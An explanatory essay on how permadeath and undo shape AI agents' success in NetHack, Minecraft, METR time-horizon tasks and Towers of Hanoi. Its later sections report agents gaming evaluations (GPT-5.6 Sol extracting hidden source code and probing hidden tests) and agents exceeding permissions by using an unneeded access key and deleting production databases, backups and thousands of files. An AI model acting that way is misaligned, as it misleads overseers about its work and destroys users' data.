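Antithesis built a system that can undo anything in NetHack. In November 2026, Ryan and colleagues reported that it finds a winning path within five minutes of real time on nearly 80% of seeds. The median time on the seeds it solves is under two minutes. They also say it can win with any kind of character.

The unsolved fifth of seeds may just need more time. If the chance of finding a win were the same in every minute, a system that solved 80% of seeds in five minutes would have a median time of about 1.6 minutes on the solved ones, which fits the reported figure. It would then solve 96% in ten minutes. But a mixture of easy seeds and some nearly impossible ones could produce the same figures.

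Antithesis sells tools for fuzzing, which means testing software by feeding it large numbers of varied inputs until something goes wrong. Grieser (2026), in *My quest to see all of Tetris*, explains how the company applies this to old Nintendo games:

1. The system starts from a known state of the game and tries a short series of random inputs.
2. It measures what those inputs did, using values from the game's memory.
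3. If the result looks interesting for the chosen goal, the system remembers it.
4. It picks a remembered state and tries again from there.

In these games, the same inputs always produce the same events, so the system saves occasional snapshots and a record of every input instead of a full copy of every state. To rebuild any moment, it loads the closest earlier snapshot and replays the inputs from there. A typical setup runs 32 copies of a game at once. If a character dies, the search loses only the latest short trial.

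Branching from a good state saves a lot of work. Suppose progress requires two unlikely events, each with a one-in-500 chance. A search that starts from scratch every time needs 250,000 trials on average to see both. If it saves the state after the first event, it needs only about 1,000 trials, 500 for each event. Moonpool, a software-testing tool, uses the same idea, which its documentation describes as focusing the search where it has already made progress.

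The search still has to choose which states to keep, and a bad choice can leave it stuck. Antithesis had this problem with Metroid, a 1986 game in which the player explores a maze of connected caves. Its system explored every part of the map it could reach, but it could not get through a red door that takes five missiles to open. It had picked up missiles early and soon used them all, partly because missiles make fights easier and partly because random button presses eventually fire them.

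Rewinding to the door was useless, since every saved state there had too few missiles. The engineers considered saving a separate state for every combination of position and missile count, but there were too many combinations. They also considered rejecting any state with fewer than five missiles, but that would have ruled out places the character can reach only by firing missiles. In the end they had the search explore every position and, at each one, prefer the state with more missiles. They also had to carry each improvement forward, so that having more missiles at one position led to having more at later positions.

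The search then got past the door almost immediately. When the engineers applied the same preference to health, the search also explored faster, because a healthy character gets further. It began collecting health and missiles from weak enemies that kept reappearing. The original problem resembles the abandoned blindfold in NetHack, because the character could go back to any moment near the obstacle and still lack what it needed.

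### What the AI agents contributed

Ryan began fuzzing NetHack in 2020, and by November 2026 AI agents were using the system. Ryan and colleagues compare it to a programming language in which the author describes only part of a task, and search and optimisation fill in the rest. They write that capable AI agents using the system can beat NetHack in 30 seconds.

Suppose an agent instructs the search to reach the Gnomish Mines with at least 30 hit points and as much food as possible. The search would try thousands of ways to do it and return one that worked. The agent would need to know which milestones and supplies matter, but it would not have to choose correctly in every fight, because the search could replay the fight until it went well. The agent's job would be much easier than Astra's on Hardfought, where every decision was final.

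### Why a winning path is not a winning player

According to Grieser, Antithesis normally counts a game as beaten once it has found a set of inputs that wins, rather than building a robot that watches the screen and reacts. This is the right standard for software testing, since one sequence of inputs that triggers a bug is enough to show that the bug exists. An agent under permadeath, however, needs a policy that chooses well whatever happens next.

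Undoing death can make a huge difference to an agent's results. Suppose a weak character has to walk past ten monsters, each of which kills it 90% of the time. A search that saves after every success and reloads after every death needs about ten tries per monster, or 100 in all. In the finished path, the character walks past all ten unharmed. An agent that copied the same behaviour in new games would survive about once in ten billion games.

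The search also reveals how random events turn out before the player commits to an action. On a fixed seed, NetHack's random numbers come in a fixed order, and a harmless extra action can change which number decides the next important event. A player on TASVideos used this to get a wish from a magic lamp on the first rub, by bumping into walls beforehand. The most bumps this player remembers ever needing was seven. If each roll had a 20% chance of a wish, a player who could choose among zero to seven bumps would have eight rolls to pick from and an 83% chance that at least one was good, compared with 20% for an ordinary player.

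Replaying the path with the same seed wins every time. With different random numbers, the replay fails soon after the first fight that goes differently, because the list of inputs doesn't change in response.

A winning path proves that its dungeon could be won by someone who knew every random event in advance. Human winning streaks can't show whether the games that experts lose could also have been won this way.

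### Go-Explore and the problem of luck

*Go-Explore* (2019) described the method earlier and applied it to Atari games. The program stores promising states, returns to one of them and explores from there. The best-known test was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must cross rooms full of hazards to reach a few widely spaced rewards.

Being able to try moves from a saved state was not enough for that game. UCT, a standard search method that simulates many possible continuations, scores zero. Another method that looks further ahead reaches 5,600. *Go-Explore* attributes the gap to how these methods search, because looking deeper finds the first few rewards but not the more distant ones. A later paper, *First return, then explore* (2020), reports scores well above the human world record of 1.2 million.

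Go-Explore also has a second phase, which makes its results less dependent on luck. After the search finds a good path, the program trains a policy to achieve the same result despite random disturbances, so the policy has to learn how to respond when events depart from the path. This would be much harder in NetHack, because its dungeon is new in every game, while Montezuma's Revenge always has the same rooms.

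In one version of Go-Explore, a trained policy plays its way back to a remembered state instead of loading it. Montezuma's Revenge gives the player several lives, and losing one doesn't lower the score, so this policy learned to die on purpose to skip a hazard or return to a room's entrance faster. It often reached the treasure room on its last life, and a bug in the research version of the game then stopped it from going on to the next level. Ending each run at the first death solved this problem.

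Sacrificing lives was the right strategy given how the policy was scored. Its behavior also shows that an agent trained where death carries little penalty can learn habits that would be disastrous under permadeath.

### Respawning in Minecraft

Respawning is a weaker kind of undo than loading a checkpoint, because the rest of the world carries on.

| Rule after a death | What the player gets back | What remains lost |
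|---|---|---|
| Permadeath | Nothing | The character, its items and its dungeon |
| Respawning | A living character | Items not recovered in time, and anything destroyed |
| Latest checkpoint | The whole world as saved | Progress since the save |
| Rewinding search | Any earlier moment | Only computing time |

The four Gemini agents that beat the Ender Dragon suffered the losses in the second row. One burned to death carrying twelve blaze powder, an ingredient for the items that open the way to the dragon. A monster's fireball destroyed another pile of dropped items. The team took more than six hours to get blaze powder home.

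Later, an agent drowned while carrying all twelve finished items, called Eyes of Ender. Dropped items vanish after a few minutes, so two agents told a nearby teammate the exact location and the deadline. The teammate collected all twelve with two and a half minutes to spare. An agent playing alone would have had to return from its respawn point before the items vanished.

Respawning also let the team practise. The dragon killed the agents 69 times, and between attempts they wrote rules, such as never to wait on the arrival platform. About 21 hours into the run, one agent realised that ten crystals kept healing the dragon. The team destroyed them over the next four hours and forty minutes, and the crystals stayed destroyed no matter how often the agents died. By contrast, a NetHack player who reaches Medusa in one game out of ten would need about 690 games to face her 69 times.

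Like the Atari policy, these agents used death to their advantage. When the dragon got stuck, they jumped into the void to respawn at their beds. This left the dragon's area empty and reset it. On one occasion, all four did this within six minutes. Faldor and colleagues note that human players use the same shortcut.

Such deaths make the total of 605 a poor measure of how carefully the agents could play. If the rate of one death per eleven minutes held, a player with a single life would have roughly one chance in 10^65 of lasting 27 hours. But agents with only one life would have had a reason to play differently, and nobody has tested how much safer they would become.

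### When respawning does not bring back what matters

In September 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI broadcast a 141-hour test in which GPT-6 Astra played Minecraft. Astra got further in that test than any previous AI system, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. *Vals AI评测GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Astra had collected six blaze rods and three ender pearls, both needed for Eyes of Ender.

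Astra put its valuable items in an unprotected chest beside its bed, so progress from more than a hundred hours of play depended on that one chest. A creeper, a monster that explodes, then blew up both the chest and the bed. The bed was Astra's respawn point, where its character would return after dying.

For several hours afterwards, Astra did little except farm potatoes, although viewers urged it to keep exploring and fighting. Its notes included the sensible rule to carry important items and never leave them in an unprotected chest. But it also became wary of green objects and had to remind itself that the tall green things ahead were sugar cane, not creepers.

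Both news reports describe this behaviour in emotional terms, with IT之家 writing of frustration and Tom's Hardware of a model that seemed sad and defeated. There may be a simpler explanation. If an agent's notes contain many warnings about loss but little about how to rebuild, farming will look like the safest next step every time it reads them. IT之家 says researchers have not settled on an explanation, and a single run isn't enough to show which one is right.

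The position was not strictly a dead end, since the world still contained more blazes and more of the monsters that drop pearls. Three pearls were also only a quarter of the twelve the Gemini team needed for its Eyes. Respawning kept a win possible, but it did not return the lost items or make the agent replace them. In the three-state model, the run was contaminated and the agent's recovery rate was close to zero for several hours.

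### How much of NetHack's difficulty comes from permadeath?

These cases suggest that permadeath accounts for a large part of NetHack's difficulty. With unlimited undo, a search finds a way to win most dungeons in minutes, while 99.5% of games on public servers end without a win. The Gemini agents also won a long game despite dying hundreds of times.

But the comparison is far from controlled. The Antithesis system and Astra on Hardfought are different kinds of player, and they also face different rules about death. The Antithesis system can run many games in parallel and see the results of its choices before keeping them, while Kenny's agent played three games, one decision at a time. The Minecraft team played a different game on its Easy setting, where monsters do less damage and hunger cannot kill. The team's software interface also reported blocks hidden behind solid rock and the dragon's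 internal state.

Being able to respawn doesn't guarantee success. Astra won NetHack with one life per game, but in another game, where it could respawn, an explosion wiped out its main supplies. This doesn't show that respawning hurts, because the two tests used different games and different harnesses.

A fair test would give one model the same harness, NetHack seeds and total number of actions, and change only what happens after a death. The agent would either start again in a new dungeon or resume from the last staircase, with fresh random numbers so that it could not exploit results it had already seen. PRO-LONG's repeated games on one seed come closest to this test so far, but the agent kept only its knowledge and had to restart from the first turn. If a model that usually loses could win with checkpoints after a few deaths spread across the dungeon, its main problem was accumulated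 risk. Repeated deaths at Medusa would mean that it mainly lacked preparation or knowledge.

Some evidence already suggests that undo alone is not enough. Ryan started work on NetHack in 2020, when Antithesis was still building its tools, and the company announced fast and reliable wins only in 2026. The Metroid search could return to any moment but still used its missiles too early. Grieser's Tetris search got stuck at level 160 for a time. In Antithesis' *What’s the hardest part of the original NES Castlevania?*, the hardest obstacle was three crushing machines that the company estimates a five-year-old could probably get past, while the final boss was easy.

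## How do roguelikes compare with other long tasks given to AI agents?

AI agents can undo more of their mistakes in most other long tasks than in a roguelike. An agent that breaks a program can go back to an earlier version of the code, and one that fails a puzzle can usually restart it. Work on live data is the main exception, because one command can permanently destroy files.

| Task | Steps | Can the agent undo an error? | Can it detect one before harm? | Where is the danger? | Cost of one failure |
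|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack | 10,000 to 100,000 turns | Often, but never death | Wounds and hunger, yes; missing protections, rarely | A small share of turns | The whole run |
| Software with tests and version control | Tens of actions, more for long jobs | Yes | Usually, if a test covers it | Whatever the tests miss | Another attempt |
| ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games | Varies by level | Yes, by resetting the level | Yes, once it knows the rules | Before it knows the rules | Extra actions |
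| TextQuests text adventures | Up to 500 | Yes, by restoring any earlier step | Rarely, if it has lost a vital item | A few puzzles and items | Some of the 500 steps |
| Towers of Hanoi, 20 disks | 1,048,575 moves | Not without failing the test | Yes, by comparing several answers | Spread almost evenly | The whole attempt |
| Live files and databases | Sometimes one command | Only from a backup it can't damage | Yes, by checking the target first | A few destructive commands | From minutes of work to irreplaceable data |

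The number of steps is the least informative column in the table. A small model completed the Towers of Hanoi task without a mistake, even though the task has 28 times as many moves as Astra's winning NetHack game had turns. By contrast, an agent working on live data can do its worst damage with a single command.

NetHack is hard because it combines the properties in the other columns. Some of its deadliest errors come without warning, and no legitimate command reverses a death. Minecraft is milder because dead players respawn, while Slay the Spire has permadeath but much shorter runs. The damage from a NetHack death is still limited, since the player can always start another run.

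### Software work and METR's time horizons

Programmers keep their code under version control, which saves earlier versions of a project so that they can return to them. They also write tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should. An agent that uses both can notice an error when a test fails and go back to a version from before the error.

The best-known measure of how long a software task an agent can finish is METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on most of the tasks, runs the agent six times on each, and fits a curve to the results. In its usual form, the curve is

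success rate on a task that takes a person time *t* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)^*β*)

Here *T* is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals *T* divided by 4^(1/*β*). In METR's 2025 paper, the 80% horizon is a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a *β* between 1 and about 0.77. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80% figure as more useful for deciding how much work an agent can do without review.

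The 50% horizon has grown quickly. Metavert lists about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later with about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR published its latest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 2025 ratio still holds, the 80% horizon would be about 7 to 10 hours.

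These numbers are rough. Cotra's 95% range for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

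Agents can also exploit the tests used to score them, and passing an exploitable test doesn't show that the work is right. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, or submitted work designed to reveal a task's hidden tests. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if such attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Success in NetHack is harder to fake because the character either ascends or doesn't, although a bot exploited the game in 2019 by predicting its random number generator.

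Some other long tasks have no automatic test. METR's update included tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates of time horizons with data that OpenAI published on research work inside the company. At 80% success, the METR-style horizon for the same models was 33 times as long as the internal one. For the best models on September 1, the METR-style estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. Impossible tasks may explain part of the gap, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If more than a fifth of the internal tasks were impossible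 for any agent, none could reach 80% at any length.

An agent with a long time horizon will not necessarily survive a long roguelike. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the time horizon doesn't measure how many chances an agent has to ruin a task. Task length is also an inconsistent measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the half-life model, in which every extra minute adds the same risk of failure.

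METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because a different person could do each one. A game of NetHack can't be split up this way, because each stretch of play depends on what came before.

### Games with a way back

In ARC-AGI-3, a wrong guess about a game's rules does little harm, because the agent can reset the level and the rules stay the same. ARC Prize scores agents on how few actions they need, compared with the median person who completed the level. In its stronger harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

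Astra's way of learning from wrong predictions would be dangerous in NetHack. When it could write code, Astra built small models of each game, used them to plan moves, and checked their predictions against what happened on the screen. In one maze game, it started with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat and later for moving patrols. A wrong prediction lost Astra a few actions, and it then corrected the model. A NetHack agent can't safely test whether it can touch a cockatrice, because doing so can kill its character. It has to learn that from a guide, the source code or an earlier character's death.

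ARC Prize points out that its games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world. A plan that worked once in a deterministic game will work again from the same position, but a sound plan in NetHack can fail because a random roll favors a monster.

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 25 text adventures from the 1980s that can take people more than 30 hours. Unlike in a roguelike with permanent death, the agent can return to any earlier point, because the harness saves the game at every step. The steps it has already used still count toward the limit of 500 per run. Models played notably better with this feature than without it.

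The models still finished few of the games. Without hints, the best model of mid-2025, Grok 4, averaged 31% of the way through, and with the official hint booklets it averaged 61%. Claude Opus 4 completed the most games with the booklets, four of the 25. Today's models would probably do much better, but the mistakes are still useful to study. As the history grew longer, models often incorrectly recalled picking up items. In one game, most of them climbed a cliff and then couldn't get down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just followed.

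An agent restores an old save only if it suspects that something has gone wrong. A death makes that obvious, but an agent that wrongly believes it has a key has no reason to go back. An agent may also discover its mistake too late to fix it. If an agent with a 500-step limit realizes at step 400 that it left something vital behind at step 100, it can restore the game, but it has only 100 steps left to redo 300 steps of work.

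Phan and colleagues score an agent by the furthest progress it made at any point, so its score doesn't drop if it later ruins its position. BALROG's progression score also doesn't drop when the character dies.

### A million moves without an error

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Language models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

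In November 2025, a system called MAKER completed the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move. The system, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason in writing before it answers. About 1 in 1,000 of its normal-length responses was wrong. At that rate, a single model making every move would finish without an error about once in 10^455 attempts.

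MAKER combines three techniques.

Each model call makes one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history, so old mistakes and long prompts can't make new errors more likely. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew.

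**Voting.** For each move, MAKER asks the model repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose each response is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong responses agree with each other, which is the worst case. Then

probability that the vote is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

and for a task of *s* steps

probability of no errors = (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)^(−*s*)

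For the 20-disk puzzle, this gives:

| Error rate per response | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 0% | 0% | 34% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, so the run took at least 3.1 million responses. At an error rate of one in 1,000, each extra vote in the required lead lets the system handle a task about 1,000 times as long. However, the system has to vote on every move. If each call made many moves, two responses would seldom agree on the whole sequence, and the computation needed to reach a decision would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

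**Rejecting suspect answers.** MAKER threw away any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, a hundred times the usual rate. Such responses were rare, so rejecting them hardly changed the average error rate. It mainly reduced the number of moves on which several responses were wrong together. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of one in 1,000, the first two responses would both be wrong on only about one move in the whole puzzle. This happened much more often when the researchers accepted long responses and repaired bad formatting. Even with the stricter rules, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

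### Why voting suits the puzzle better than a dungeon

MAKER chooses each step by a vote among sampled answers before acting, so permadeath alone doesn't prevent the method from working. A NetHack agent could sample ten answers before every action without the game clock advancing. If it had a 99% chance of getting each of 300 dangerous decisions right and its errors were independent, sampling until one action led by three votes would raise its chance of surviving them all from 5% to 99.97%.

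However, errors in a roguelike are unlikely to be independent. If the model fails to recognize that the character lacks protection from Medusa, every response will have the same gap. Suppose the same 1% average comes from 297 decisions with an error rate of 0.4% and three on which the model is wrong 60% of the time. The agent would survive all 300 about 2% of the time without voting and 1.2% with it. Voting almost eliminates errors on the 297 easier decisions, but makes them more likely on the three hard ones, where the model is usually wrong.

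The puzzle also suits MAKER in ways that a dungeon would not. Each step has one correct move, so MAKER can count votes by exact match. In a fight, backing away, throwing a dagger and drinking a potion may all be reasonable, so the votes would split. The position of the disks contains everything the next call needs, while a NetHack agent may need to know when it last prayed. Meyerson and colleagues also gave the model the winning strategy in advance. They describe their result as a test of execution rather than insight, and leave open which tasks cannot be divided into such small steps.

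Some questions in NetHack have one checkable answer, such as what the next step on a known route is or how many turns have passed since the last prayer. Ordinary code can answer these with less computation than a vote, and Astra's helper programs already handled the tedious parts of play.

### When agents delete real data

In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, was doing a routine task for a startup called PocketOS. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, reports that the agent found an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the production database that customers depend on, and deleted the database and then the backups. Smith and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, both give the time as nine seconds.

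Nothing stopped the agent from using a key that its task didn't require or from deleting the backups. Those backups protected against a failed disk but not against the agent's own actions. Similarly, copying a NetHack save file doesn't protect the player if the next command erases the folder holding the copy.

A case from November 4, 2026 ended better. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted the autumn syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). Claude was no more careful than the agent at PocketOS, but Baude got the files back because Dropbox, the storage service, kept older versions where Claude couldn't touch them.

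Agents have also mistaken real data for a test copy. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database it mistook for a test database, and the backups restored only part of the data. In a Russian report on the incident, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, Antipov (2026) draws a lesson about the danger of unlimited permissions. In September, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was supposed to change only a test copy of a project. Cross reports that it deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds because it misjudged where the copy ended, after encountering a Windows feature that makes one folder point to another. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes the deletion as alleged.

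These two cases are the closest parallel to a roguelike death. The command may have been right for a test copy, where a mistake does almost no harm, and the fatal error was the agent's false belief about where it was running the command. A check immediately beforehand, such as listing what the command would delete and confirming which database the agent was connected to, could have exposed the error.

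Supervising the deletion as it happened would not have helped, because nobody can read and stop 466 deletions per second. The protection has to be in place beforehand, as with an amulet of life saving.

Nobody knows how common such accidents are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data-security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Calculating a rate would also require a count of the tasks that went well.

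### Does permadeath set the bar too high?

For most work, it does. Surviving 37,140 turns half the time requires no more than one death per 53,600 turns, and very little office or software work needs anything like that. How reliable an agent must be depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a successful task saves *g* hours of work and a failed one costs *L* hours to put right. Using the agent pays if

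chance of failure < *g* / (*g* + *L*)

If a success saves one hour and a failure destroys data that takes 2,000 hours to rebuild, the agent must succeed more than 99.95% of the time to save time overall. With a backup that takes four hours to restore, the threshold falls to 80%. No likely improvement in the model could make up for the lack of a backup.

Retrying also helps, but less than it would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. If an agent succeeds half the time and a test catches every failure, at least one of five independent attempts should succeed 97% of the time. But according to METR, on tasks near the limit of its ability, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, five attempts raise its overall success rate only from 50%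 to 66%.

Meyerson and colleagues accept that large real-world tasks can often succeed despite a few errors. They chose a task that allows none because it forces a system to handle errors too rare to appear in a shorter test, and because some safety-critical systems can't tolerate any.

Roguelikes also exaggerate the risk of irreversible errors because the agent faces danger alone. A company can limit an agent's permissions or require a person to approve each deletion, but a NetHack player can't change the game's rules to make cockatrices harmless.

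### What a success rate leaves out

Forgiving tests have the opposite fault. Under a plain success rate, an agent that gives up scores the same as one that erases the disk, because both have failed the task. Two agents that each complete 80% of their tasks get the same score, even if one always fails harmlessly and the other destroys something in one failure out of 40, which is one task in 200. Over 200 tasks with no backup, the second agent has a 63% chance of causing at least one permanent loss.

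Agents may also learn bad habits from tests in which mistakes have no lasting consequences. An agent that trains on disposable copies is not penalized for a reckless deletion if it still completes the task. The Atari policy that learned to die on purpose shows that training can produce such habits. But nothing in the deletion cases shows that training caused them, and broad permissions, misplaced keys and confusion about folders are enough to explain them.

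Roguelikes resemble other long tasks only in a narrow way. Few jobs require tens of thousands of safe steps in a row, but many include a few that can't be undone, and an agent has to recognise those before it acts. NetHack tests this skill along with many others, such as fighting and finding food, so a death doesn't show which skill the agent lacked.

A more direct test would count destructive actions separately from failures. Researchers could give an agent the same job in a disposable copy and in what appears to be a live system without backups, and see whether it checks more carefully in the live one. They would need many runs, because even if none of the about 1,000 runs in METR's standard evaluation contained a destructive action, the true rate could still be as high as one in 330.
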